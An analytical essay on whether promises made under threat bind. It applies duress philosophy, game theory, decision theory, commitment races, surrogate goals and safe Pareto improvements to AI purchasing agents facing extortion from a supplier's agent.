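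According to Hawley, Seana Shiffrin thinks that a promise doesn't bind if the threatener dictated it, but can bind if the victim proposed it as a negotiating move. A traveller who says "Let me go and I'll send you five pounds" has used promising for his own ends. Like Deigh, Shiffrin wants people to be able to make commitments to each other even in hostile conditions, and she thinks that a promise the victim initiates can make moral progress possible.

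A highwayman who knew about this distinction could exploit it by pointing his gun and waiting for the victim to offer a promise. Chwang, following Nozick, notes that people can coerce without stating any terms. The distinction is more convincing when the victim had several ways out and chose to offer a promise than when a promise was plainly the only thing the threatener would accept.

Even Shiffrin denies that the threatener gains a right to performance. Saprai (2019), in *Promising Under Duress*, replies that she should have returned to Hobbes's view that the threatener does gain one, because it fits our moral and legal practices better and makes moral progress more likely. The law partly supports him, since a voidable contract gives the threatener a right until the victim cancels it, but that right is much weaker than the one Hobbes had in mind.

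### Other people who rely on the promise

Sometimes a threatener forces someone to make a promise to an innocent person. In one of Chwang's examples, Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house, and Charlie knows nothing about the threat. Chwang thinks the promise itself has no moral force, but that Charlie's reliance on it gives Bill a reason to help. Bill would have the same reason if he had never promised but Charlie reasonably believed that he had. Hawley agrees. She thinks it would be dangerous to let threats create full promissory obligations, even to innocent people, because others might then enforce those obligations.

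It matters whether Bill's reason to help comes from Charlie's reliance on him or from a valid promise. If Bill tells Charlie about the threat in time for Charlie to find another helper, reliance gives Bill little reason to turn up, but a valid promise would still bind him until Charlie released him. The law can be harsher on the victim. For example, an innocent bank can enforce a guarantee that someone was coerced into giving.

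Other people can also come to depend on a promise made to the threatener. In Hawley's example, a lecturer promises to mark a colleague's exams because he threatens to bad-mouth her to the dean. She doesn't owe him the marking. But he now won't do it, and his students can't graduate unless someone does, so she may have to do it for their sake. Her partner, whose weekend the marking ruins, may fairly say that she should have put up with the bad-mouthing.

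### The insincere promise

The lecturer's partner is objecting to what she said, which is a different matter from whether she should now keep her word. Making a promise you don't intend to keep is a separate wrong from breaking one. As Hume observed, a promise expresses an intention to perform, so someone who promises without that intention lies as soon as they speak. A traveller who never means to pay the highwayman has lied even if he later pays, whereas one who means to pay and changes his mind a week later has not.

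If the promise doesn't bind, that can therefore excuse the traveller for keeping his money, but not for saying he would send it. He also can't defend himself by saying he secretly withheld his agreement. Hume thought a secret intention makes no difference to what a speaker owes, though words plainly spoken in jest don't bind. Gilbert doubts that people can even set out to agree without committing themselves. She adds that if they do, they are normally responsible for the losses of anyone who reasonably relies on them.

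Hawley suggests that coerced lies aren't really lies. She starts with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which persecutors force a Christian to insult Christ, knowing that he doesn't mean it. Roy Sorensen calls this kind of statement an assertion, and so a forgivable lie, while Tim Kenyon compares it to a line in a play. Hawley argues that asserting something normally makes you answerable for its truth, but that a threat can prevent this in the same way that it prevents a promise from binding.

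Unlike the Christian's words, an insincere promise to a highwayman works only if the highwayman believes it. Hawley's argument also covers attempts to deceive, but she insists that they still need a justification, which depends on how serious the threat is and who might be harmed. So the traveller has to be able to defend making the promise, whether or not we call it a lie.

The victim of a highwayman may usually make a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If he may injure the highwayman to save his life, it is hard to see why he may not deceive him. Adam Smith thought a robber could not complain of being deceived by someone who might justly have killed him. Smith still found some fault in making the promise and said that a brave man would rather die, but few people would ask that much. A better objection is that the deception will make later kidnappers less ready to trust their prisoners.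 Deception is also harder to defend when the threat is small or the victim has an honest way out, as the lecturer did.

### An agent that will not lie

An AI agent trained never to lie, even to a threatener, can't use the traveller's defence, but in the leak variant it may not need to. If it promises to pay $30,000 on Friday, and the supplier will still have the stolen data then, refusing on Friday would be as dangerous as refusing today, so the agent can sincerely intend to pay. This is Chwang's slow robbery, in which the promise adds no further reason to pay.

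The difficulty begins if the threat ends before the money is due. Suppose the stolen files describe a product that the manufacturer will announce on Thursday, after which a leak would do no harm. On Wednesday the supplier's agent demands a promise of $30,000, payable on Friday. An honest agent can make that promise only if it intends to pay, but by Friday the danger will have passed.

Chwang compares this kind of problem to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, drinking a toxin would make you ill for a while. A rich person will give you a lot of money at midnight if, at that moment, you intend to drink the toxin in the morning. You keep the money even if you never drink the toxin. Kavka thought a rational person couldn't form the intention, because they would know that by morning they would have no reason to drink. Other philosophers think the benefit of having the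 intention can make it rational to form the intention, and even to drink.

The table shows what each view implies for the agent, assuming that Kavka is right and that the agent has no reason to pay on Friday apart from the promise.

| View | Does the promise bind on Friday? | Could the agent honestly make it on Wednesday? |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero, Chwang | No | No |
| Hobbes | Yes, until the law releases the manufacturer | Yes, unless it expects the manufacturer to plead duress |
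| Hume | No, as long as ignoring such promises serves the public | No |
| Adam Smith | To some degree, unless a more important duty conflicts | Yes, if it expects no such conflict |
| Gilbert | Yes, but other reasons may outweigh it | Yes, if it expects the promise to prevail |
| Shiffrin | Only if the buying agent proposed it | Only if the buying agent proposed it |
| Saprai | Yes, and the supplier gains a right | Yes |
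| Dougherty, extended to promises | No | No |

Under Dougherty's principle, the promise is invalid even though the leak would hurt the manufacturer and not its agent. In one of his cases, a terrorist will bomb a city unless a farmer agrees to be pinched. The farmer's consent is invalid even though the bomb would hurt other people, because the farmer can object to having those people's safety depend on the answer.

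The views that most favor the victim on Friday leave an honest agent worst off on Wednesday, because an agent that knows its promise won't bind can't sincerely make it. The manufacturer may then suffer a leak that a less scrupulous agent would have prevented by promising. Adam Smith suggests one way around this. The agent could intend to pay because it keeps its word to everyone, and its promise would then be sincere even though the supplier had no claim to the money.

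But Smith's gentleman promised his own five pounds, while the $30,000 belongs to the manufacturer. If the agent knows that the manufacturer refuses to pay extortion, it can't honestly write "we will pay you on Friday", even if it is willing to keep its own word.

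## When does it pay to refuse, or to promise and then not perform?

A manufacturer that cares only about money can avoid paying an extortionist in two ways. Its agent can refuse to promise anything, or the agent can promise the $30,000 and the manufacturer can withhold it once the parts have arrived. Promising and then not paying avoids the risk of a $200,000 stoppage that comes with refusing. But suppliers learn what to expect from a buyer, and their expectations affect whether they make threats and what they ask for.

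### The threat game

Game theorists would treat the parts case as a game with four moves:

1. The supplier threatens or stays quiet. Threatening costs it k, which covers things like legal risk and wasted time.
2. The agent either yields, by promising to pay the demand D, or refuses. The chance that it yields is p.
3. After a refusal, the supplier either carries out the threat, at a cost of c to itself, or backs down and ships.
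4. After a promise, the supplier ships, and the manufacturer either performs or repudiates. The chance that it performs is q.

The usual way to solve such a game is to start from the last move. Once the manufacturer has the parts, paying would cost it $30,000 and gain it nothing, so it breaks its promise. After a refusal, withholding the parts would cost the supplier $10,000 and gain it nothing, so it ships. An agent that expects the supplier to ship anyway will refuse, and a supplier that expects the refusal will make no threat. This reasoning assumes that both sides stay free to reconsider and that neither cares about later deals.

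A threat like this therefore works only if the supplier can bind itself to do something it would rather not do, or can make the agent think so. Suppose it can bind itself, perhaps because its developer trained its agent to follow through every time. Its average profit from threatening is then

pqD − (1 − p)c − k

The supplier collects D only if the agent yields and the manufacturer then performs. It pays c whenever the agent refuses, and it pays k whether the agent yields or refuses. Threatening is profitable when the supplier's net total is positive.

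The supplier demands $30,000, and withholding costs it $10,000. If threats cost nothing to make and the manufacturer always keeps its promises, the supplier breaks even when the agent yields 25% of the time and profits when it yields more often. If the agent yields half the time, the supplier profits only if the manufacturer pays more than a third of what it promises. At exactly a third, the supplier collects an average of $5,000 per threat, which equals the average cost of punishing refusals.

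If an agent always says yes, the supplier never has to pay c, so threatening the agent is profitable whenever qD is greater than k. If threats are free, even a manufacturer that honors only one coerced promise in fifty will attract them. If each threat costs the supplier $3,000, the supplier can't expect to profit as long as the manufacturer honors no more than one promise in ten.

A bluffing supplier never incurs c either, and it profits whenever pqD is greater than k. This makes bluffs harder to discourage than real threats, but the buyer loses nothing by refusing them.

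The formula assumes that withholding the parts hurts the supplier. If steel prices have made the contract a loss for the supplier, c is negative, and a policy of refusal can't deter the supplier and only leaves the buyer without its parts.

### Promising without paying

Chwang argues that a coerced promise is poor evidence that the victim intends to keep it, which is a reason to expect q to be low. A supplier that agrees with him can adapt in several ways.

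The supplier can ask for more, since a buyer that plans to repudiate has little reason to haggle over the amount. If the agent yields half the time and the manufacturer honors one promise in ten, a demand for $30,000 loses the supplier $3,500 on average, but a demand for $190,000 earns it $4,500. This works only if q stays the same as the demand grows, and a manufacturer would probably fight harder against a bill for $190,000.

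Asking for cash is simpler because the agent has to pay now or refuse, so q drops out of the formula. A supplier that expects to collect on a third of the promises made to it should prefer any cash payment above $10,000 to a promise of $30,000.

If the manufacturer can't pay at once, the supplier can ask for security. Privateers kept a ship's officers until the owners paid, and Schelling's prisoner told his kidnapper a secret that could be used against him. The supplier could ask for a deposit with a third party, or send the parts in ten batches and collect $3,000 after each. If the manufacturer then stopped paying, it would save only $3,000 before the supplier withheld the remaining parts.

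So repudiation works mainly against threateners who don't know the buyer's record or can't get anything better than a promise. The manufacturer could try to limit them to promises by giving its agent no power to pay on the spot or pledge security. If the company is also known to repudiate, its agent has almost nothing to offer an extortionist. But this protects the manufacturer only if the supplier knows it before making the threat. A supplier that finds out afterward may feel bound to carry the threat out.

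### One threat at a time, or one rule for all of them

An agent that considers each threat separately compares $30,000 with $200,000 and yields whenever it thinks the supplier has more than a 15% chance of following through. Suppliers can do this calculation too, so they'll expect such an agent to yield to any convincing threat.

The alternative is to choose a policy. The table compares six policies, assuming that suppliers know the policy, threats cost nothing to make, and suppliers always carry out their threats when the agent refuses.

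| Buyer's policy | Supplier's average profit from a threat | Buyer's average loss per threat |
|---|---|---|
| Always promise, always perform | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Always promise, perform one time in ten | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Always promise, never perform | $0 | $0 |
| Yield half the time, always perform | $10,000 | $115,000 |
| Yield 24% of the time, always perform | −$400 | $159,200 |
| Always refuse | −$10,000 | $200,000 |

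The second and third policies stop working once suppliers ask for cash, even though they look best. Of the rest, the two that make threats unprofitable also cost the buyer the most if a supplier threatens anyway. A refusal policy therefore relies on few suppliers making threats. Always refusing beats always paying if it deters at least 85% of the suppliers that would have threatened a buyer known to pay. Yielding half the time is a poor compromise, because suppliers still profit from making threats and half of their threats end in a stoppage.

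Adopting a policy of refusal is different from following it once a supplier has made a threat that it will carry out. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, separates the two with a story about a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The father takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, then tells the robber to go ahead. The robber can no longer influence him, so he can only run. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit thinks that what the father does under its influence is still irrational.

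Later in the same chapter, Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One has a bomb that would kill them both, and he makes the other work as his slave by threatening to set it off. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, even when ignoring them will be worse for him. Then the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, since the risk was small and the slavery was wretched, but irrational to die rather than hand over a coconut.

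A developer can accept all of this and still build an agent that refuses. But a capable agent can follow Parfit's reasoning during a negotiation. It can work out that the threat is real, that refusing will cost $170,000 more than paying, and that its policy of refusal has already failed to prevent this threat. If that persuades it to pay, it never really had such a policy, and a supplier that has dealt with it before may know this.

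### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit also described a case in which you do better if you are someone who keeps promises. Your car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and a stranger stops. You have no money with you, so you promise a large reward if the stranger drives you home. You are transparent, meaning you can't lie convincingly. Once you're home, paying will only cost you money. But if you would refuse to pay then, the driver can tell, and leaves you in the desert.

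*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) puts the traveller's possible loss at $1,000,000. If the reward is $1,000, the traveller is much better off being known as someone who pays. The puzzle is whether paying can be rational once the traveller is safe.

Decision theorists disagree about whether you should pay the driver after the rescue. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects from now on, and paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. If you follow this theory, you would keep the money, so the driver predicts this and never gives you the ride. Updateless decision theory recommends following the policy that looked best before you learned where you would end up. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), holds that your way of deciding determines both what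 you do at home and what the driver predicted you would do. Both updateless and functional decision theory recommend paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the desert case with a game in which a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it foresees that you will leave $1,000 in a second box. Both boxes are transparent, so you can see the million before you choose. Most philosophers would take the extra $1,000, though many would pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two choices are exactly equivalent, and suspect that the moral overtones of the desert case sway people. That seems plausible, since only the desert case involves a promise.

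This dispute matters less for an AI agent than it might seem. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a follower of causal decision theory can commit to a policy in advance if it expects to benefit. A developer can make that commitment for an agent by training it to keep its word. The other side doesn't need a perfect lie detector to judge whether it will. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* likens modelling how someone decides to judging them by their reputation, and a supplier can judge an agent by records of how it behaved in earlier deals.

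In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) reaches a similar conclusion without any predictors, by adapting Hume's example of two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours two weeks from now, and I'm about to sell up and retire to Florida, so my reputation here no longer matters to me. You'll help me only if I sincerely assure you that I'll help you in return. I could give a sincere assurance and later break it, but I can't plan to do both, because an assurance I already plan to break isn't sincere. The best plan I can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and Gauthier thinks this gives me a good enough reason to help you when the time comes. As Parfit (2001) describes Gauthier's theory, an act is rational if it results from a disposition that we can expect to be best for us. Parfit denied this in the cases of the robber and the coconut.

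MacIntosh (2013) summarises a test from Gauthier's article, under which it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect doing so to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. Paying the driver passes the test, because you're better off at home without the $1,000 than dead in the desert. Carrying out a failed threat does not, because the supplier ends up $10,000 worse off than if it had never intended to carry it out. If every supplier followed this test, none would carry out a costly threat just because the buyer had refused.

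But a manufacturer that pays a supplier $30,000 after being coerced passes the test too, since it would otherwise have lost $200,000. The test covers only what the promise achieved after the supplier made the threat, and leaves out whether the supplier would have threatened a buyer known to break coerced promises.

The driver and the extortionist would act differently if they knew that their targets never paid. The driver would leave you to die in the desert, while the supplier would deliver the manufacturer's parts. A reputation for keeping promises therefore gets you rescued in the first case but attracts threats in the second.

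Suppose the driver had scattered nails on the road to sell rides to stranded travellers. The roadside conversation could be the same, and a traveller with a flat tyre would still want the driver to believe his promise to pay. But if travellers are known to pay, drivers will scatter more nails and strand more people. Shipowners faced the same conflict over ransom bills.

So an agent could have good commercial reasons to keep its promise to an honest driver and break its promise to the one with the nails. The two cases differ on Elhauge's question about threats, which is whether the harm would have happened anyway. By that test, the supplier in the non-renewal variant is like the honest driver if it would really rather end the contract than renew at the old price. But the agent can't always tell, because suppliers have an incentive to hide what they would have done without the prospect of payment.

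### Yielding just rarely enough

An agent can make threats unprofitable without refusing all of them. In *How to give in to threats (without incentivizing them)*, Mikhail Samin proposes that the agent give in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better to propose a fair deal.

The idea comes from a story by Yudkowsky about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose an equal split is fair. Someone who rejects every offer below $5 gives proposers a reason to be fair, but gets nothing from the ones who aren't. Samin would accept an offer of $4 slightly less than five times in six. The proposer, who keeps $6 each time Samin accepts, then averages a little under $5 and would have earned more by offering half. By the same calculation, Samin would accept even $1 slightly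 less than five times in nine.

The right probability of giving in to a threat depends on how much a refusal hurts the threatener. In Samin's version of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who never swerves gains 5 points if you swerve and loses 100 if you don't. A fair arrangement would give each driver 2 points. You can swerve 97% of the time and the stubborn driver will still average less than that.

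The parts case is much less favourable. The fair outcome is the contract as signed, which gives the supplier nothing extra, and withholding the parts costs the supplier only $10,000. To make the threat unprofitable, the buying agent must yield less than 25% of the time. If it yields 24% of the time, a threat costs the buyer $159,200 on average, only a fifth less than if it always refused. If withholding cost the supplier $270,000, the agent could yield 89% of the time and cut its average loss to $48,700. Random yielding is most useful against threats that would badly hurt whoever carried them out.

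Making the random choice before promising also lets an agent be honest, because it can then keep every promise it makes instead of performing only some of them.

The agent needs a good estimate of the supplier's costs, though, and the supplier gains by exaggerating them. If the agent believes the cost is $270,000 when it is really $10,000, it yields 89% of the time and the supplier earns $25,600 per threat. Samin advises anyone who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse. An agent with partial information could assume the lowest plausible cost, which usually means refusing most of the time.

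Repeated attempts cause more trouble, because a supplier that is refused could quietly drop the matter and try again in a new conversation. If an agent has a 24% chance of yielding to each attempt, it has about a two-thirds chance of yielding at least once in four attempts. It should therefore make one random draw per dispute and remember the result, but an agent like Ash, which has no record of what happened in another channel, couldn't do this.

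Readers of Samin's post found a related weakness in the ultimatum game. A proposer splitting $10 can first offer you $1, which you accept about half the time, and then offer a fair $5 if you refuse, earning $7 on average. Samin replied that you should reject all early offers, explain your policy, and choose at random only on the final offer. But one reader objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternative is worse than they thought. An agent that treats every better offer as a trick will lose good deals, and there may be no simple rule that avoids this while also preventing the trick.

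### When the supplier has already committed

All these policies work by changing what the supplier expects. But the supplier may have chosen its own policy before it learned anything about the buyer's.

DiGiovanni objected in 2023 to the advice that agents should simply commit to fair demands and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. That advice assumes the other side will look at your policy and choose its best response. But you don't do that yourself, to avoid being exploited, so you can't be confident that the other side will.

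DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), explains why a bargainer might choose not to read the other side's plan before committing. Suppose each side can register its program, the procedure it will use to bargain, on a trusted server. Bob can avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can anticipate this and write a program that demands more from anyone who has read it first, since they are probably planning to adapt. Bob may then prefer to commit without reading hers, risking a fight for the chance of a better deal. A program that lowers its demands after detecting a clash has the same problem, because Alice can demand more of that program too.

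DiGiovanni's June 2026 model has two stages. In the second, the bargaining stage, each agent knows which program the other has chosen, and they either reach a deal or fall back on what they said they would do without one. Most of the important choices come in the first stage, when each agent can commit to limits on its program, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. An agent that isn't ready to commit might close its channel to show that an early demand can't influence it. The other agent might do the same, and then neither knows what the other has committed to.

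In the threat game, p is the supplier's *estimate* of how likely the agent is to yield. A supplier that commits to a threat without checking the buyer's policy has to use its estimate for buyers in general. If it thinks 60% of them pay, it expects to earn $14,000 per threat and will threaten everyone, including a buyer that never pays. That buyer then loses $200,000, even though its policy would have deterred any supplier that knew about it. If enough buyers refuse, the estimate falls below 25% and the threats stop for everybody, but each buyer would prefer that the others take the losses needed to lower it.

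Samin argues that the agent should respond with the same probability as before even if the threatener commits first, because giving way would reward early commitments. This is good advice for discouraging future threateners, but it doesn't help with one that has already misjudged the agent. A reader of the post added that the threatener faces the same choice as its target, since each would like to ignore the other's policy and have the other adapt. Cooperation among targets might give them the advantage, but other factors could favor threateners.

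How much this matters depends on the setting. DiGiovanni models two agents meeting with no effects on reputation, no private information and fully credible commitments, and leaves out their developers' choices. A buyer of brake parts with years of transactions behind it is in a very different position, because its suppliers have plenty of evidence about how it responds and little to gain from ignoring that evidence. DiGiovanni doubts that past behaviour would be so informative in a high-stakes dispute between advanced AIs, because the evidence might come from disputes with lower stakes and opponents who reasoned differently. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but that the common arguments for expecting this don't establish it.

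### Races to commit

If the side that commits first can make the other adapt, both will want to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the danger of this for agents that choose only by expected consequences. They threaten others when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. In a game of Chicken between two such agents, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

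An agent in a hurry also commits before it has thought things through. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into war even though neither set out to extort anything.

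Updateless agents don't automatically escape this problem. They can avoid commitments that are merely foolish by doing what a wiser version of their earlier self would have committed to. But as DiGiovanni argues, two agents that both refuse to let the other's demands influence them are still playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each will demand more if it expects the other to back down, and nothing guarantees that their guesses will match.

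The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an AI could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, which left a more modest proposal for stopping slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster. That may be the more useful aim. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, are also meant to make failed bargaining less destructive.

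Buyers in ordinary commerce have some protection that Kokotajlo's AIs lack, because courts can cancel a coerced promise and most suppliers want further orders. But Kokotajlo notes that software can make commitments that people find hard to keep. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but couldn't bind herself to do it. The developer of a supplier's agent can write "never ship after a refusal" into its instructions in a minute, and the developer of a buying agent can write "never pay after a threat" just as fast. If both do so without telling each other, the factory will stop when the supplier's agent makes a threat.

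### Mistaking a warning for a threat

A policy of refusal is only as good as the agent's ability to recognise threats. Suppose the buying agent handles 2,000 contracts and in ten of them mistakes a supplier's real cost increase for extortion, each time refusing to pay $30,000 and losing $200,000 as a result. The ten mistakes cost $1.7 million more than paying would have, about as much as paying 57 extortionists $30,000 each.

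Samin's readers raised the same problem using the example of a boulder. If one rolls towards your car, you should swerve, whatever your theory of threats. But if people know that you swerve for boulders, a threatener has reason to appear just as unable to change course. Large companies already do something like this when they assign complaints to customer service staff who can't offer refunds. A supplier could use an agent that can't ship for less than $130,000 and truthfully say that the agent has no choice.

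Samin argues that the right response depends on why the boulder is there. An agent should swerve if the boulder came loose by itself, but refuse if someone pushed it to make the agent swerve, or turned themselves into a boulder for that purpose. So the buying agent should consider the intentions of whoever wrote the supplier's agent's instructions. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is like the boulder that came loose by itself, because it wants to recover its loan and would repossess the house even if no threat could make the borrower pay. One reader of the post warned that ignoring that kind of "threat" would go badly.

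A buying agent can easily find some of the evidence, such as whether steel prices rose, whether the supplier asked its other customers for the same increase, and whether the old price really leaves the supplier with a loss. If the evidence is unclear, the agent should compare the costs of the two possible errors. Refusing a warning costs $170,000 more than paying. Paying an extortionist costs $30,000 now, plus the cost of any further threats the payment attracts.

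### Future deals

Deterring those further threats is usually the best reason to refuse. If the agent refuses a supplier that is certain to follow through, the manufacturer loses $170,000 more than it would by paying. But if the refusal prevents six later demands for $30,000 each, it saves the manufacturer $180,000. A small firm that faces one such threat in ten years should probably pay, while a firm with 2,000 contracts should probably refuse, provided other suppliers find out.

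Other suppliers often won't learn that a customer refused a threat. The supplier that failed to extort it has no reason to advertise the failure, and the customer may be embarrassed about its stoppage. A customer that wants to deter threats has to announce its policy and let suppliers see enough of its record to believe it. A customer that has just paid benefits from secrecy, because other suppliers don't learn that threats work on it.

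Threateners care about their reputations too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the signals sent by one dispute can have opposing effects when the players expect to make or receive more threats. Withholding the parts costs the supplier $10,000, but if this convinces even one other customer to pay $30,000, the supplier comes out ahead. Backward reasoning suggested that a supplier would ship after a refusal, but that may no longer be true when more customers are watching.

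Repudiating is also worth less in a long relationship. If a manufacturer promises the $30,000 and then keeps it, the supplier will want cash next time and may refuse other kinds of credit as well. If the supplier is the only source of the parts, that could soon cost the manufacturer more than $30,000. A manufacturer that can switch to another supplier once the parts arrive has much less to lose.

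## Can an agent blunt threats without breaking its word?

There are two ways to reduce the damage from threats without breaking any promises. A developer can give the agent an extra goal that diverts threats towards something harmless, or the principal can take away the agent's power to give in. Both avoid the problems of refusing every threat or repudiating promises. An agent that always refuses leaves its principal exposed to harm when a supplier threatens anyway, and a company that repudiates its agent's promises soon finds that nobody accepts them.

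### A goal made to be threatened

Suppose Alice worries that someone will demand money and threaten to kill her. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that she makes herself care enormously about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing her.

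The sphere is a surrogate goal. A developer can shape what an AI agent responds to, whereas people can hardly choose what to care about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann gave them that name the following year, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of research from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

In the parts case, the manufacturer could have its agent treat the supplier burning $10,000 of its own money as seriously as a stoppage. The supplier can then threaten to burn the money unless the agent promises $30,000, and ship the parts on time whether or not the agent agrees. Burning the money costs the supplier as much as withholding the parts. If the agent yields to either threat half the time and the manufacturer always pays what its agent promised, the supplier gains the same amount on average from either threat.

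| Average result per threat | Threat to withhold the parts | Threat to burn $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's profit | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Manufacturer's loss | $115,000 | $15,000 |

The supplier does equally well with either threat. The manufacturer saves $100,000 on average because a refusal no longer stops its factory. It still pays $30,000 half the time, so a surrogate goal makes failed threats harmless but doesn't reduce extortion payments.

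The method also depends on the manufacturer keeping its word. If it honored promises made to prevent a stoppage but broke promises made to prevent a burning, suppliers would go back to threatening stoppages. Duress law could instead make the harmless threat more profitable than the developer intended. A court might be less willing to cancel a promise made to prevent a burning, because wasting your own money is generally lawful and the manufacturer could safely have ignored the threat.

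Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should leave threats exactly as attractive to threateners as before. Making threats more attractive would invite extortion, and making them less attractive would give threateners a reason to punish anyone who adopts the goal, which they would do by targeting what the victim really cares about. A commitment never to give in carries the same risk of punishment. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal also spares the principal from estimating who would win a dispute, which the principal would have to do before offering the supplier a fixed sum to leave it alone.

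A supplier that earns the same from both threats might still choose the harmful one. The agent could discourage this by yielding to threats of a stoppage only 49% of the time. A supplier would then earn $9,600 on average from threatening a stoppage, $400 less than from threatening to burn money. The drawback is that some suppliers won't know about the surrogate goal, and each threat from them would cost the manufacturer another $1,700 on average.

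### Getting the threatener to believe it

A threatener acts on what it believes the agent cares about. If the supplier thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, it will threaten to withhold the parts. The agent then responds as it would have without the surrogate goal, so the manufacturer is no better or worse off.

In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes the difficulty of showing others that an agent has a surrogate goal. Agents usually reveal their goals through their behaviour, but a good surrogate goal has no effect on ordinary work. A buying agent that chases late deliveries on 2,000 contracts plainly cares about deliveries, but nothing in its record shows that it minds when people burn money. It could prove that it does by spending the manufacturer's money to stop people burning theirs, but that would be wasteful.

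Letting suppliers inspect how the agent works might solve this. A reputation for honesty might help too, since a supplier could ask an agent that never lies about itself whether it has the goal. But once the agent has the goal, the manufacturer has an incentive to hide it, because suppliers can't exploit a goal they don't know about. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. A manager who discovers that the agent paid $30,000 to stop a supplier from burning $10,000 may also want to switch the agent off, and a supplier may expect that.

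A supplier that believes in the goal may still know something the developer doesn't. Suppose it has found another customer for the parts, so withholding them would cost it only $4,000. It then earns an average of $13,000 by threatening a stoppage, compared with $10,000 by threatening to burn $10,000. The developer could make the agent equally afraid of a $4,000 burning, but then every supplier could use that cheaper threat, including those that would lose $10,000 by withholding parts. When threateners have private information, Baumann sees no way to deflect more threats without weakening the agent's bargaining position.

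### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that are certain to leave every player at least as well off, however their representatives would have played. Surrogate goals are a special case of these changes.

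Their main example involves two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Both countries have to arm, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no armies and send only their leaders to make claims. Two rival leaders in a desert do little harm, so this outcome is worth 1 to each country, but the commissions must treat it as if it were worth −3, the same as war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one.

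Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this is safe under two assumptions. The commissions never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. If both hold, the leaders clash in exactly the cases where the armies would have fought, and nobody has to predict how often that is. For example, in the game's symmetric equilibrium each country makes an armed claim a quarter of the time, so they fight in one game out of 16 on average. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

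An ordinary compromise would require the countries to agree on what each would get without it. In Chicken, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both reject a coin toss to decide who swerves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by having players first agree what they will do for each combination of symbolic tokens, then choose their tokens. In one version of Chicken, the agreement includes payments between the players and moves every payoff halfway towards 5. Each driver then loses 2 points in a crash instead of 9, while winning is still worth 5. The drivers face the same strategic choice, but with less at stake. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements available much more often.

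Companies that can't inspect each other's software could use commitments that are easier to check. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that a player can see the other break. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. A supplier's promise never to withhold parts would qualify, since the buyer will notice if they don't arrive. A company that wants such an arrangement needs others to be able to rely on its promises.

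*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes another option, called renegotiation, for agents that can read each other's programs. An agent keeps its original plan but adds a step. If both agents have this step, they work out what their original plans would lead to, and each names an outcome that is better for both. If they name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original plans.

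Suppose the buying agent plans to refuse and the supplier's agent plans to withhold the parts if it does. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each side prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least until it gets as much as it would from its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one side better off without hurting the other. In the parts case, the efficient outcomes are delivery with or without the extra $30,000. The manufacturer would lose at most $30,000 instead of $200,000, and the supplier would at worst break even instead of losing $10,000. Neither side would end up worse off than if it had given way.

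### Testing the idea on language models

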